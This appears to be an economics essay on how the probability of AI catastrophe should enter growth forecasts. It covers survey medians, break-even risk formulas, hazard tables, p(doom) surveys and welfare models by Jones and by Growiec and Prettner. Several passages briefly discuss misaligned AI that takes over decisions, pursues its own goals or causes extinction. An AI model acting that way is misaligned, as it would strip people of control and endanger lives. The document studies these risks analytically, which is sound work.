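The published spread of answers limits how many economists could have been in this position. Under rapid progress, three-quarters of them (by weight) gave a 10th percentile of 0% or higher for growth in 2045–49, so at most about a quarter can have entered −100%, and the true share may be much smaller. It is impossible to tell how many put the chance of catastrophe at 3% or 8%.

There are still good reasons to use medians. In a sample of 64 equally weighted economists, one who typed −100% by mistake would lower the average growth forecast by about 1.6 percentage points. Karger and colleagues also cite evidence that combining forecasts percentile by percentile may be more accurate than pooling whole distributions. The median is the better summary for questions such as how fast the economy will most likely grow, but it is a poor guide to decisions in which the worst outcomes matter most.

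In practice, a reader can treat the 2.5% and the 3.5% much like forecasts that assume alignment and control succeed. If the probability of failure is 10%, the error would be about a third of a percentage point, so adjusting these figures for failure would double-count very little.

The survey's policy questions have the same weakness. One proposal was a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the US government would spend about 0.4% of GDP a year on making AI more capable. The economists expected it to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth to 2030, or 0.2 under rapid progress, and 55.8% of them supported it, compared with 21.1% of superforecasters. If such a programme added 0.2 points to growth in successful futures but also raised the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%, median growth would still rise slightly, from 3.37% to 3.43%, on the assumptions in the table.

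### The probability below zero growth

Karger and colleagues also chart the pooled curves, which include the extreme views that a median leaves out. The growth charts run from 0% to 10%, with labels for the probability beyond each end.

| Growth in 2045–49 | Below 0%, unconditional | Below 0%, rapid | Above 10%, unconditional | Above 10%, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7.2% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
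| AI experts | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 5.8% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

The 7.2% covers every outcome below zero, from five years of mild decline to extinction, so it is not the economists' estimate of the chance of disaster. The median economist's three unconditional answers for 2045–49 were 0.4%, 2.5% and 5.0%, and a normal curve fitted to them puts about 7% of its probability below zero without assuming any catastrophe.

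In every group, the probability of an outcome below zero is lower under rapid progress, even though respondents who feared catastrophe mostly connected it with rapid progress. Faster progress shifts the whole distribution upward, so fewer ordinary bad outcomes fall below zero, and this evidently outweighs any added risk of disaster. The label doesn't separate these two effects.

A normal curve also misrepresents the beliefs of someone who expects 3.5% growth but sees a 10% chance of losing everything. Those beliefs have two peaks, near 3.5% and at −100%, while a normal curve has only one. If the fit gives equal weight to answers of −100%, 3.5% and 7%, the curve centres on about −30% and puts three-quarters of its probability below zero, several times as much as the respondent did. A few such respondents could account for a good part of the 7.2%.

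The variance analysis might also have dropped some economists who worried about catastrophe. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance and sees a 10% risk of catastrophe if it happens and none otherwise. The overall risk is 1.4%, so the economist correctly enters −100% at the 10th percentile for rapid progress and an ordinary figure at the 10th percentile for the unconditional forecast. The fitted curve is then extremely wide for rapid progress and narrow for the unconditional forecast, which can look mathematically impossible. Karger and colleagues removed impossible combinations, which made up about 16% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2045–49. They acknowledge that some could result from the curve-fitting rather than confused beliefs. Whether the removal affected anyone worried about catastrophe depends on whether Karger and colleagues trimmed the extremes first.

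### Scenarios about capability

The three scenarios vary AI's capabilities but not people's control over it. Karger and colleagues told respondents to consider capabilities rather than adoption, and to remember that regulation or social norms might delay a system's use.

A capability counts as achieved only if it costs no more than hiring a person and is about as reliable as a professional doing the same task. Every scenario therefore assumes a small degree of alignment, because a system that often ignored its instructions would not be reliable. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI agents run a publishing house and a film studio as well as very good chief executives would, and self-driving taxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers. An AI system can do its daily work reliably and still pursue its own aims when it gets the chance, and reliability does not prevent misuse. The scenario therefore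 does not imply that the control problem has been solved, though readers could easily picture it that way.

In a separate question, respondents estimated the chance that by the end of 2030 leading AI systems would generally carry out requests correctly, avoid obvious harms and need little oversight. This is fairly close to estimating the chance that alignment will succeed in everyday use. But the growth forecasts did not depend on the answer, so nobody had to forecast growth if AI were highly capable but not safe. Respondents would have to do so if the scenarios varied control as well as capability.

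The scenario question also assumes that humanity survives until the end of 2030. Respondents had to imagine a panel of experts voting at that point on which of three scenarios best fits the world. Their probabilities for the three had to add up to 100%, which left no option for a world without a panel. This hardly matters for the forecasts to 2030 unless someone expects extinction within five years. For the 2050 forecasts, the assumption leaves open what happens in the two decades after the vote.

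### The Clark Center poll

The Clark Center regularly polls panels of economists, usually on current policy questions. In September 2026, it polled them about the risks of AI, after current and former Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. Duncan Weldon's article introducing the poll, *AI Risks* (Clark Center Forum, 2026), opens with those warnings and explains the term "P(doom)", the chance that AI causes an extinction-scale event.

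Weldon then turns to other AI risks, which he says few people can safely ignore, whether or not they take the scenario seriously. He adds that cynics might suspect AI companies of talking up their technology before selling shares. The poll asked about the risk from the investment boom, and whether overvalued companies and a concentration of spending in a few of them endanger the wider economy. The largest technology companies are set to invest around $800 billion this year. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, which it considers normal for a major new technology.

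The OECD and the IMF have warned about the same danger. It does not depend on alignment or control, so we can learn nothing about p from the answers. An economist might think extinction likely or impossible, whether they expect a crash or think the boom is harmless.

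## What changes when failure gets a probability

A forecaster who gives failure a probability can work out how high that probability must be before AI's expected effect on output turns negative. This threshold depends on how much AI adds if it succeeds and how much a failure destroys. It can be a few per cent for extinction, and is usually far higher for losses an economy recovers from.

### The break-even failure probability

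Set output without AI at 1. Let g be the gain if AI succeeds and L the loss if it fails, both as shares of output without AI. Expected output with AI is then

(1 − p) × (1 + g) + p × (1 − L).

AI breaks even when this equals 1, which happens when the expected gain, (1 − p) × g, equals the expected loss, p × L. Solving for p gives

break-even p = g ÷ (g + L).

The table applies this to the gains that Korinek and colleagues calculate for 2030.

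| Loss if AI fails | Modest (GDP 1.6% higher) | Substantial (8.3% higher) | Extreme (32% higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 24% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 14% | 39% |
| 10% | 14% | 45% | 76% |
| 1% | 62% | 89% | 97% |

When g is small, the break-even probability of total loss is almost the same as g. A 1.6% gain in output therefore compensates for at most about a 1.6% chance of losing everything. A failure that costs 1% of GDP would have to be more likely than not to cancel even this modest gain.

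Here p is the risk that AI adds to those a world without AI would face, such as pandemics and wars. If AI helped prevent some of these, a forecaster would subtract that reduction in risk before using the table.

The break-even probability also depends on the baseline used to measure L. In the table, a 10% loss leaves output 10% below the path without AI. If a catastrophe instead destroyed 10% of an economy that AI had already enlarged, output in the substantial scenario would fall from 108.3 to 97.5, and the break-even probability would be 77% instead of 45%. In the extreme scenario, output would fall from 132 to about 119, which is still above the path without AI, so no probability of such a loss would cancel the gain.

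The formula covers a single year, but extinction in 2030 would also remove the output of every later year, while the gains from successful AI might keep growing. It also gives a dollar lost the same weight as a dollar gained, so an even chance of doubling the economy or losing all of it breaks even. Few people would accept that bet with their own income. The formula also puts no value on lives beyond what people produce. Economists handle the last two problems with utility functions and a value of life, which can change the answer greatly.

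### Output in 2050

From the economists' survey, Karger and colleagues extrapolate US output in 2050 of $54.7 trillion under rapid AI progress and $43.7 trillion in the unconditional case. A 20% chance of total loss removes the gain in expected output, since 0.8 × 54.7 is 43.8. A 10% chance removes half of it. If failure would leave the economy at half of $43.7 trillion rather than at zero, the break-even probability rises to about 33%.

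The $43.7 trillion already reflects some chance of rapid progress, so the 20% is the additional risk at which rapid progress stops looking better than the expected path. Compared with a world without AI, the gain would probably be larger and the threshold higher.

The threshold also depends on whose growth forecasts are used. The AI experts in the same survey expected growth under rapid progress to rise from 3.7% in 2025–29 to 5.3% in 2045–49, while their unconditional forecast rose from 2.5% to 3.0%. Extrapolating these forecasts in the same way makes the rapid-progress economy about 1.5 times as large as the unconditional one, which puts the break-even chance of total loss at about 34%. By this measure, people who expect more growth from AI can accept more risk, even if they are no better informed about it.

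### Averaging levels instead of growth rates

These calculations average the size of the economy. Averaging annual growth rates instead gives a misleading result when one of the rates is −100%.

Suppose an economy of size 100 has, over five years, a 95% chance of growing by 3.5% a year and a 5% chance of total loss. It ends at 118.8 in the first case and zero in the second, so its average size is 112.8, equivalent to growth of 2.4% a year. Compounding the average growth rate understates this. That rate is 0.95 × 3.5 − 0.05 × 100, or about −1.7% a year, which would shrink the economy to 92.

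The two results differ because compounding the average rate counts the same risk five times, which would be right if the economy faced a new 5% chance of destruction every year. The gap widens over 25 years, when the average of the levels is 225 and compounding −1.7% gives 66.

Averaging levels also has a drawback, because the fastest-growing futures dominate the average. If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 7% a year, an economy that starts at 100 will be at either 100 or 543 after 25 years, with an average of 321. Steady growth at the average rate of 3.5% would give only 236. A small chance of explosive growth can therefore greatly raise expected output, while a small chance of extinction lowers it, so a forecast that includes only one of them is biased.

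### A yearly risk over many years

Many estimates of catastrophe are hazards, meaning the chance that something happens in a given year if it has not happened already. With a constant yearly hazard h, the chance of at least one event in T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that large language models had reached several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The table includes both figures.

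| Yearly hazard | Over 5 years | Over 25 years | Over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 20% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 22% | 53% |
| 1.5% | 7.3% | 31% | 68% |

A forecaster looking five years ahead could reasonably leave out an event with a 0.3% chance of happening each year. Over 25 years, the chance that it happens at least once is about one in fourteen. An institution that extends its forecast from 2031 to 2051 without revisiting the exclusion is therefore making a much stronger assumption, even if the wording stays the same.

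A constant hazard is a simplification, because both AI and the precautions against it will change. The biologists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* expected safeguards to bring the risk most of the way back to its baseline. More capable systems could raise it again. The median expert in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Going by those dates, a hazard estimated from today's systems would be out of date for much of a 25-year forecast.

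### Where p could come from

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so estimates of p come from people's judgement. The newest estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, but much of the difference comes from differing definitions of catastrophe.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, its survey covered catastrophes that kill over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe of that size a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

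A Delphi study gives much higher numbers. Experts in such a study answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. If organisations and governments added no AI-specific precautions, the experts on average gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 (confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). They gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance (15.1% to 27.5%). These intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average and are much narrower than the range of individual opinion.

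Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, a loss above $100 billion, or comparable damage to society, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, the top category runs from $100 billion to over $10 trillion, and experts were to choose the highest level any type of harm reached. A loss just over $100 billion with no deaths therefore counts as catastrophic. That is about 0.3% of US GDP and only a little more than the OECD's worst AI incident.

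If every event in the 21.5% cost the United States $100 billion, the expected loss would be 0.07% of one year's GDP. If every event cost $10 trillion, it would be about 7%. The same p can therefore imply a negligible loss or one equal to most of the gain in the substantial scenario. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different types of harm may not be equally severe.

LEAP also covered smaller events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031, which implies roughly a 15% chance overall by that year. That is lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for one type of risk by 2030, even though LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths is much easier to reach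 than a million. The two panels disagree, but far less than the 1% and 21.5% figures suggest.

The table puts the estimates side by side.

| Who answered | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | AI-related death of over 10% of people | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.08%; 1%; 2% (medians) |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | The same | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 1%; 5%; 10% (medians) |
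| LEAP experts | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Delphi experts | Dangerous capabilities causing over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| 46 biology and biosecurity experts | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | Each year | 0.3%, or 1.5% with stronger AI (medians) |

The 24 risks in the Delphi study overlap, so adding their probabilities would be wrong. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

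None of these questions isolates a permanent loss of control, so none provides p for disempowerment alone. LEAP's larger threshold counts deaths, so it would exclude a world in which people survived but could no longer overrule AI systems. The Delphi study put the chance of catastrophe from AI misalignment at about 9% even after cost-effective precautions, but a recoverable disaster would count as a catastrophe.

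Older surveys asked about disempowerment, though usually together with extinction. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The question had no deadline, so the answers can't be converted into a yearly hazard. When the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience an adapted version of the question before it began, the mean was 50.5%, which reflects who attends such events more than the size of the risk.

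The difference between 5% and 16.2% shows that the choice of average matters. Expected output falls in proportion to p, so someone who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean. But a few answers of 90% can raise the mean considerably, and the median limits their influence. LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, which may explain some of the gap between their figures.

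Forecasters on the same panel also disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, the same as the biologists' baseline. A quarter of forecasters said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more. If those two annual probabilities held for 25 years, the cumulative risks would be 0.1% and 22%.

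Discussion may not settle such differences. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older exercise with 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Individuals' public estimates range even more widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists figures from 0%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. It puts the estimates of several heads of AI companies at about 10–25%. It also reports that in February 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave extinction or near-extinction by 2100 an average chance of 9%, with AI accounting for about 8 percentage points. Metaculus rewards accuracy, but it could not penalize forecasters for wrongly predicting survival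 if they were dead, so this figure may be too low.

These estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. Under rapid progress, LEAP's median estimate is 5% by 2050, well below the 20% at which total loss would cancel the economists' expected gain. That estimate also covers catastrophes that most people survive, so the loss would often be less than total. On output alone, the median expert's estimate therefore favours rapid progress, while the estimates of the more worried company heads put rapid progress close to break-even or past it.

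### What the hazard looks like in the panel's answers

LEAP's figures for rapid progress also show how the panel expects risk to change over time. Going from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 implies a hazard of about 0.2% a year. Going from 5% to 10% over the following fifty years implies about 0.1%. The risk is highest early on and then halves. (The calculation is rough, since the medians for different dates may come from different people.)

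The annual hazard could fall over time because people learn to manage AI. It could also fall because surviving is evidence that AI is safe. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that advanced AI is dangerous, with a hazard of 1% a year, and otherwise it carries no risk of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 1% over 5 years, 4.4% over 25 and 10.6% over 75, very close to the panel's answers. A constant hazard of 0.2% a year matches the first two answers about as well but gives 14% over 75 years. In the first case, the average hazard falls because each decade without a catastrophe makes it more likely that AI is safe.

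The two patterns give nearly the same expected output in a forecast to 2050 but have different implications for policy. If the hazard is a steady 0.2%, a precaution that delays AI by a year avoids a year of risk. If the danger depends mainly on whether AI is safe to begin with, research that could answer that question is worth more than the delay.

Governments can also react. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The Delphi experts thought practical, cost-effective precautions would reduce the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points, to 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those precautions vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies, and the reduction cannot be attributed to any particular one.

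### Incidents, catastrophes and permanent losses

The three sizes of failure affect expected output very differently. The next table gives each an illustrative yearly chance. It assumes an economy of constant size in which a contained incident costs 0.27% of one year's GDP, a recoverable catastrophe costs 10% of GDP for three years, and a permanent loss eliminates all future output.

| | Contained incident | Recoverable catastrophe | Permanent loss |
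|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 20% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Expected reduction in GDP, year 1 | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Expected reduction in GDP, year 25 | 0.05% | 0.09% | 2.5% |
| Total over 25 years, as a share of one year's GDP | 1.4% | 2.2% | 32% |

In the first year the three cases are similar. By year 25 the permanent loss matters far more than the others, because the economy never recovers and the chance that the loss has already happened grows each year. Over the whole period, a recoverable catastrophe of this kind would have to be about 45 times as likely as a permanent loss to reduce expected output as much. The ratio would keep rising beyond 25 years.

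Contained incidents make little difference to economic forecasts, even when they are frequent. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert expects these losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference is less than 0.1% of US GDP.

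A recoverable catastrophe can be the most important of the three for an ordinary forecast. It can turn several years of growth into recession and, unlike extinction, would leave a finance ministry with an economy to manage. The 10% in the table is only a guess. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people might hardly affect output, while one that killed a tenth of the world's population could cut output by much more than a tenth, because the survivors might be unable to run power grids or ports.

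The table also treats each failure as separate. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay, argues that if AI turns out very badly, the most likely cause is a combination of smaller problems, or a "hot mess". In one version, voters blame AI for job losses and a terrorist group uses it in an attack. The US government panics and restricts new models, China begins a secret programme of its own, and one side strikes first while it believes it has an advantage. A forecaster who estimated the costs of the job losses and the attack separately would get two small numbers and leave out the cost of the war.

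### When faster progress brings more risk

So far, p has stayed the same regardless of how capable AI becomes. If failure is more likely in scenarios where AI advances fastest, it reduces expected gains most in the scenarios with the largest potential gains.

Take the 2030 results of Korinek and colleagues again, with output of 100 without AI. The chances of total loss here are purely illustrative.

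| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output if AI succeeds | 101.6 | 108.3 | 132 |
| Chance of total loss | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Expected output | 100.6 | 102.9 | 99 |

The extreme scenario goes from the best of the three to the worst, and its expected output is below that of an economy without AI.

If the three scenarios are equally likely, average output is 114 when AI always succeeds. The average chance of total loss is 10.3%. Applying that average to every scenario lowers expected output to 102.2, but applying each scenario's own risk lowers it to 100.8. The general formula, when failure means total loss, is

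expected output = (1 − average p) × average S − covariance of p and S.

The covariance is positive when p and S rise together. In this example, it removes more than half of the gain left after subtracting the average risk. The usual shortcut, multiplying a growth forecast by one minus some overall p, therefore gives too high an answer.

LEAP supports the direction of this effect but not its size in the example. Its median expert thinks rapid progress multiplies the risk of catastrophe by about twelve for 2030 and by about five for 2050 and 2100. In the rapid case, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow case. Forecasters on both sides of the debate explained that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

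But the baseline risk is low. A 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 would lower expected output in the extreme scenario by at most 1.3 points, from 132 to 130.7, which is still far above the others. The order would reverse only if the risk in the extreme scenario were close to 20% by 2030, many times the panel's median. The covariance would matter more over longer periods, when both the gains and the risks are larger.

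### What GDP leaves out

Even with a better estimate of p, GDP would still be a poor measure of what people lose, most obviously because it leaves out deaths. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a case in which AI helps many more science graduates make dangerous pathogens and plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. That is roughly $8 million a death, far more than most people produce in a lifetime, so most of the $100 billion would never appear as lost GDP.

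Theft also has little direct effect on GDP. When a fraudster uses a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account, money moves from one person to another, and the country produces as much as before. The FBI's cybercrime total could therefore triple without changing measured output.

Spending on defence against AI can even raise GDP. When a company pays an outside firm to monitor its AI systems, the payment is a cost of making its product and adds nothing to GDP by itself. But government spending on vaccines against engineered viruses, or on workers to protect the power grid, counts as final output. This spending makes people safer than they would be without it, though if AI created the threat, it only restores the safety they had before.

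Suppose output in the substantial scenario is 108.3, of which 5 is spent on protection that a world without AI would not need. GDP is still 108.3, but only 103.3 is left for everything else. The useful gain is 3.3% instead of 8.3%, and the break-even chance of total loss drops from 7.7% to 3.2%. Effective protection also lowers p, so a forecaster has to include both effects. In the modest scenario, protection costing 1.6% of output would use up the entire gain, and any remaining chance of catastrophe would leave people worse off on average than without AI.

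## Models that weigh growth against catastrophe

GDP leaves out deaths, so economists who model an AI catastrophe usually measure welfare instead. They build their models to compare policy choices, such as whether to develop AI at all or how much to spend on safety, not to predict output.

### How much extinction risk growth could justify

Jones (2023; final version 2024) treats advanced AI as a gamble in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Each year that society runs the AI, consumption per person grows by 10%, but there is some chance that everyone dies. Jones asks when society should stop running it.

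The answer depends on the value of a year of life. US agencies value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. Society should continue as long as

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth,

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. At a 1% risk the cost is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than the 10% growth. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and society should stop at once.

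As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to extra consumption, so even at a 1% risk they should stop eventually. How soon depends on their risk aversion (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while at γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The table gives Jones's results for a 1% yearly risk.

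| Risk aversion | Years to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single one. When society adopts AI, everyone dies with some probability. If they survive, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year for good. Society should adopt if the probability is below

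cut-off risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI).

Jones discounts future well-being by 2% a year, half of it for the ordinary risk of dying. If today's consumption is 1 and today's well-being is 6, then with log utility

welfare = 6 ÷ 0.02 + growth ÷ 0.02².

This comes to 350 without AI and 550 with it, so the cut-off is about 36%. (Jones uses γ = 1.01 and gets 35%.) With γ = 2, well-being in a year is 7 − 1 ÷ consumption, and

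welfare = 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + growth).

The totals are now 325 and 341.7, and the cut-off is only 4.9%. Well-being starts at 6 and cannot exceed 7, however rich people become. Even infinite consumption from the first day would raise the second total only to 350 and the cut-off to 7.1%.

Longer lives change the answer because this ceiling does not apply to them. A person who accepts the gamble is now risking death for a chance at a longer life. Suppose AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The discount rate falls to 1.5%, welfare with AI rises to 458, and the cut-off rises from 4.9% to 29%.

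A much lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the future, cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ = 2, consumption is infinite and death rates don't change. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk to 91%. Part of the reason is that longer lives mean more people alive at any time, and Jones adds up everyone's well-being. Someone who doubts that a larger population can make up for a chance of extinction will reject that result.

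The answer also varies with income. With γ = 2, people who consume half the US average value a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption, compared with six times for the average American. They would accept even the 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse.

Jones calibrates the value of life, normal growth and normal mortality to US data, but says that the 1% and 2% risks are "completely made up". In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones concedes that many people would disagree, and that this could lower the cut-offs. The 29% cut-off also depends on the assumption that people can get the medical advances only by accepting the risk now. If safer or slower AI would deliver them a decade later, most of the case for accepting a 29% risk disappears.

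The model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option to pause. Its author corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

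In the baseline, Jones assumes that AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

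| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also draws them at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the draws. It is at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. The draws with zero spending are mostly those where the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Jones concludes from these results that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified.

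These percentages look too high by the paper's own numbers. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption, after discounting and allowing for the ten years that pass first, so the reduction is worth 0.33% × 120, or 0.4 years of consumption, about a quarter of the programme's cost.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in this March 2025 version. The model treats ten years of income as one unit but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. If both used the same units, the best level of spending in the baseline would be zero, and only a risk of about 10% would justify spending 15.8%. The random draws use the same comparison, so the 8.1% average and the 65% are probably also too high.

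The case for spending smaller sums is strong even without the model. In slides from February 2026, Jones suggests that a third of 1% of US GDP is easy to justify. That is $100 billion, or about $300 for each American. If a life is valued at $10 million, this spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. Actual spending is far lower still, and DT Next puts it at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified.

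The argument is weakest on whether $100 billion would achieve that reduction, because no data exist on how well safety spending works. Under the baseline assumption, the spending would lower the risk by only about 0.001 points. The actual effect could be larger, since the first projects in a neglected field are often the most useful, or smaller, if solving the problem depends more on time than on money.

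### Slow growth and fast danger

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) considers growth and catastrophe together. Jones expects AI to accelerate growth only gradually because of "weak links", the tasks that machines can't yet do. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive, since people still have to decide what to compute.

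In one illustrative calculation, which Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports, AI replaces all cognitive labour, or half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19%. A standard formula for production with weak links gives the same figure. If a share of the tasks becomes free and unlimited, output is multiplied by

(1 − share)^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ)),

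where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With half the tasks automated and σ at 0.2, output rises by 19%. With σ at 0.5, it doubles. A critic who expects a large boost from AI would therefore start with σ.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, build the idea into a model of growth over time, calibrated to historical data. Automation helps produce new ideas, which allow more automation, but weak links slow the loop. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output in their model is just 4% higher by 2040, and growth might not explode until after 2100. Coey thinks belief in such bottlenecks largely explains why economists expect so much less from AI than the people who build it.

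A smaller increase in growth also justifies less risk. If AI raises growth to 3% a year instead of 10%, the cut-off in the single-gamble model falls from 36% to 7% with log utility, and from 4.9% to 1.5% with γ = 2.

The dangers of AI could arrive much sooner than its economic benefits. Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) describes a delay of about 75 years before growth explodes and concludes that this leaves time to prepare. But Jones points out that weak links may speed up the risks. AI has to improve nearly every task to double output, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. Someone could use a system that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology lab while most of the economy still runs as before.

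The simulated growth paths include no such attack. The slides present them first and discuss catastrophic risk separately, so the 4% forecast for 2040 also assumes that alignment and control succeed, even though one of its two authors has written more about extinction than almost any other growth economist.

Jones and Korinek have since joined Anthropic. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint of a July 2026 *Washington Post* article, quotes a concern that the public would lose out if economists who join AI companies can't speak freely. The 2023 and 2025 papers predate the move, and their conclusions hardly favour the industry, except that longer lives can justify high risks.

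### When people would prefer no transformative AI

The models above don't specify how extinction would happen, but Growiec and Prettner describe several routes. They assume that transformative AI, once developed, takes over the important decisions, either because competition pushes people to hand them over or because the AI pursues its own goals. In their good scenario, "cornucopia", the AI is perfectly aligned and maximises human welfare. The economy grows with the stock of computers and robots, at roughly the historical growth rate of computing power, 20–30% a year.

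In the bad scenarios, the AI is misaligned and may cause human extinction as soon as it takes over. Extinction may also come later, either from a random event after a long build-up of risk or because the AI gains a new capability and acts on it.

At Jones's 2% discount rate, extinction 50 years into a golden age loses about 37% of total discounted welfare, while immediate extinction loses all of it. People should therefore tolerate a higher chance of late extinction, but a forecast covering less than those 50 years would show only the golden age.

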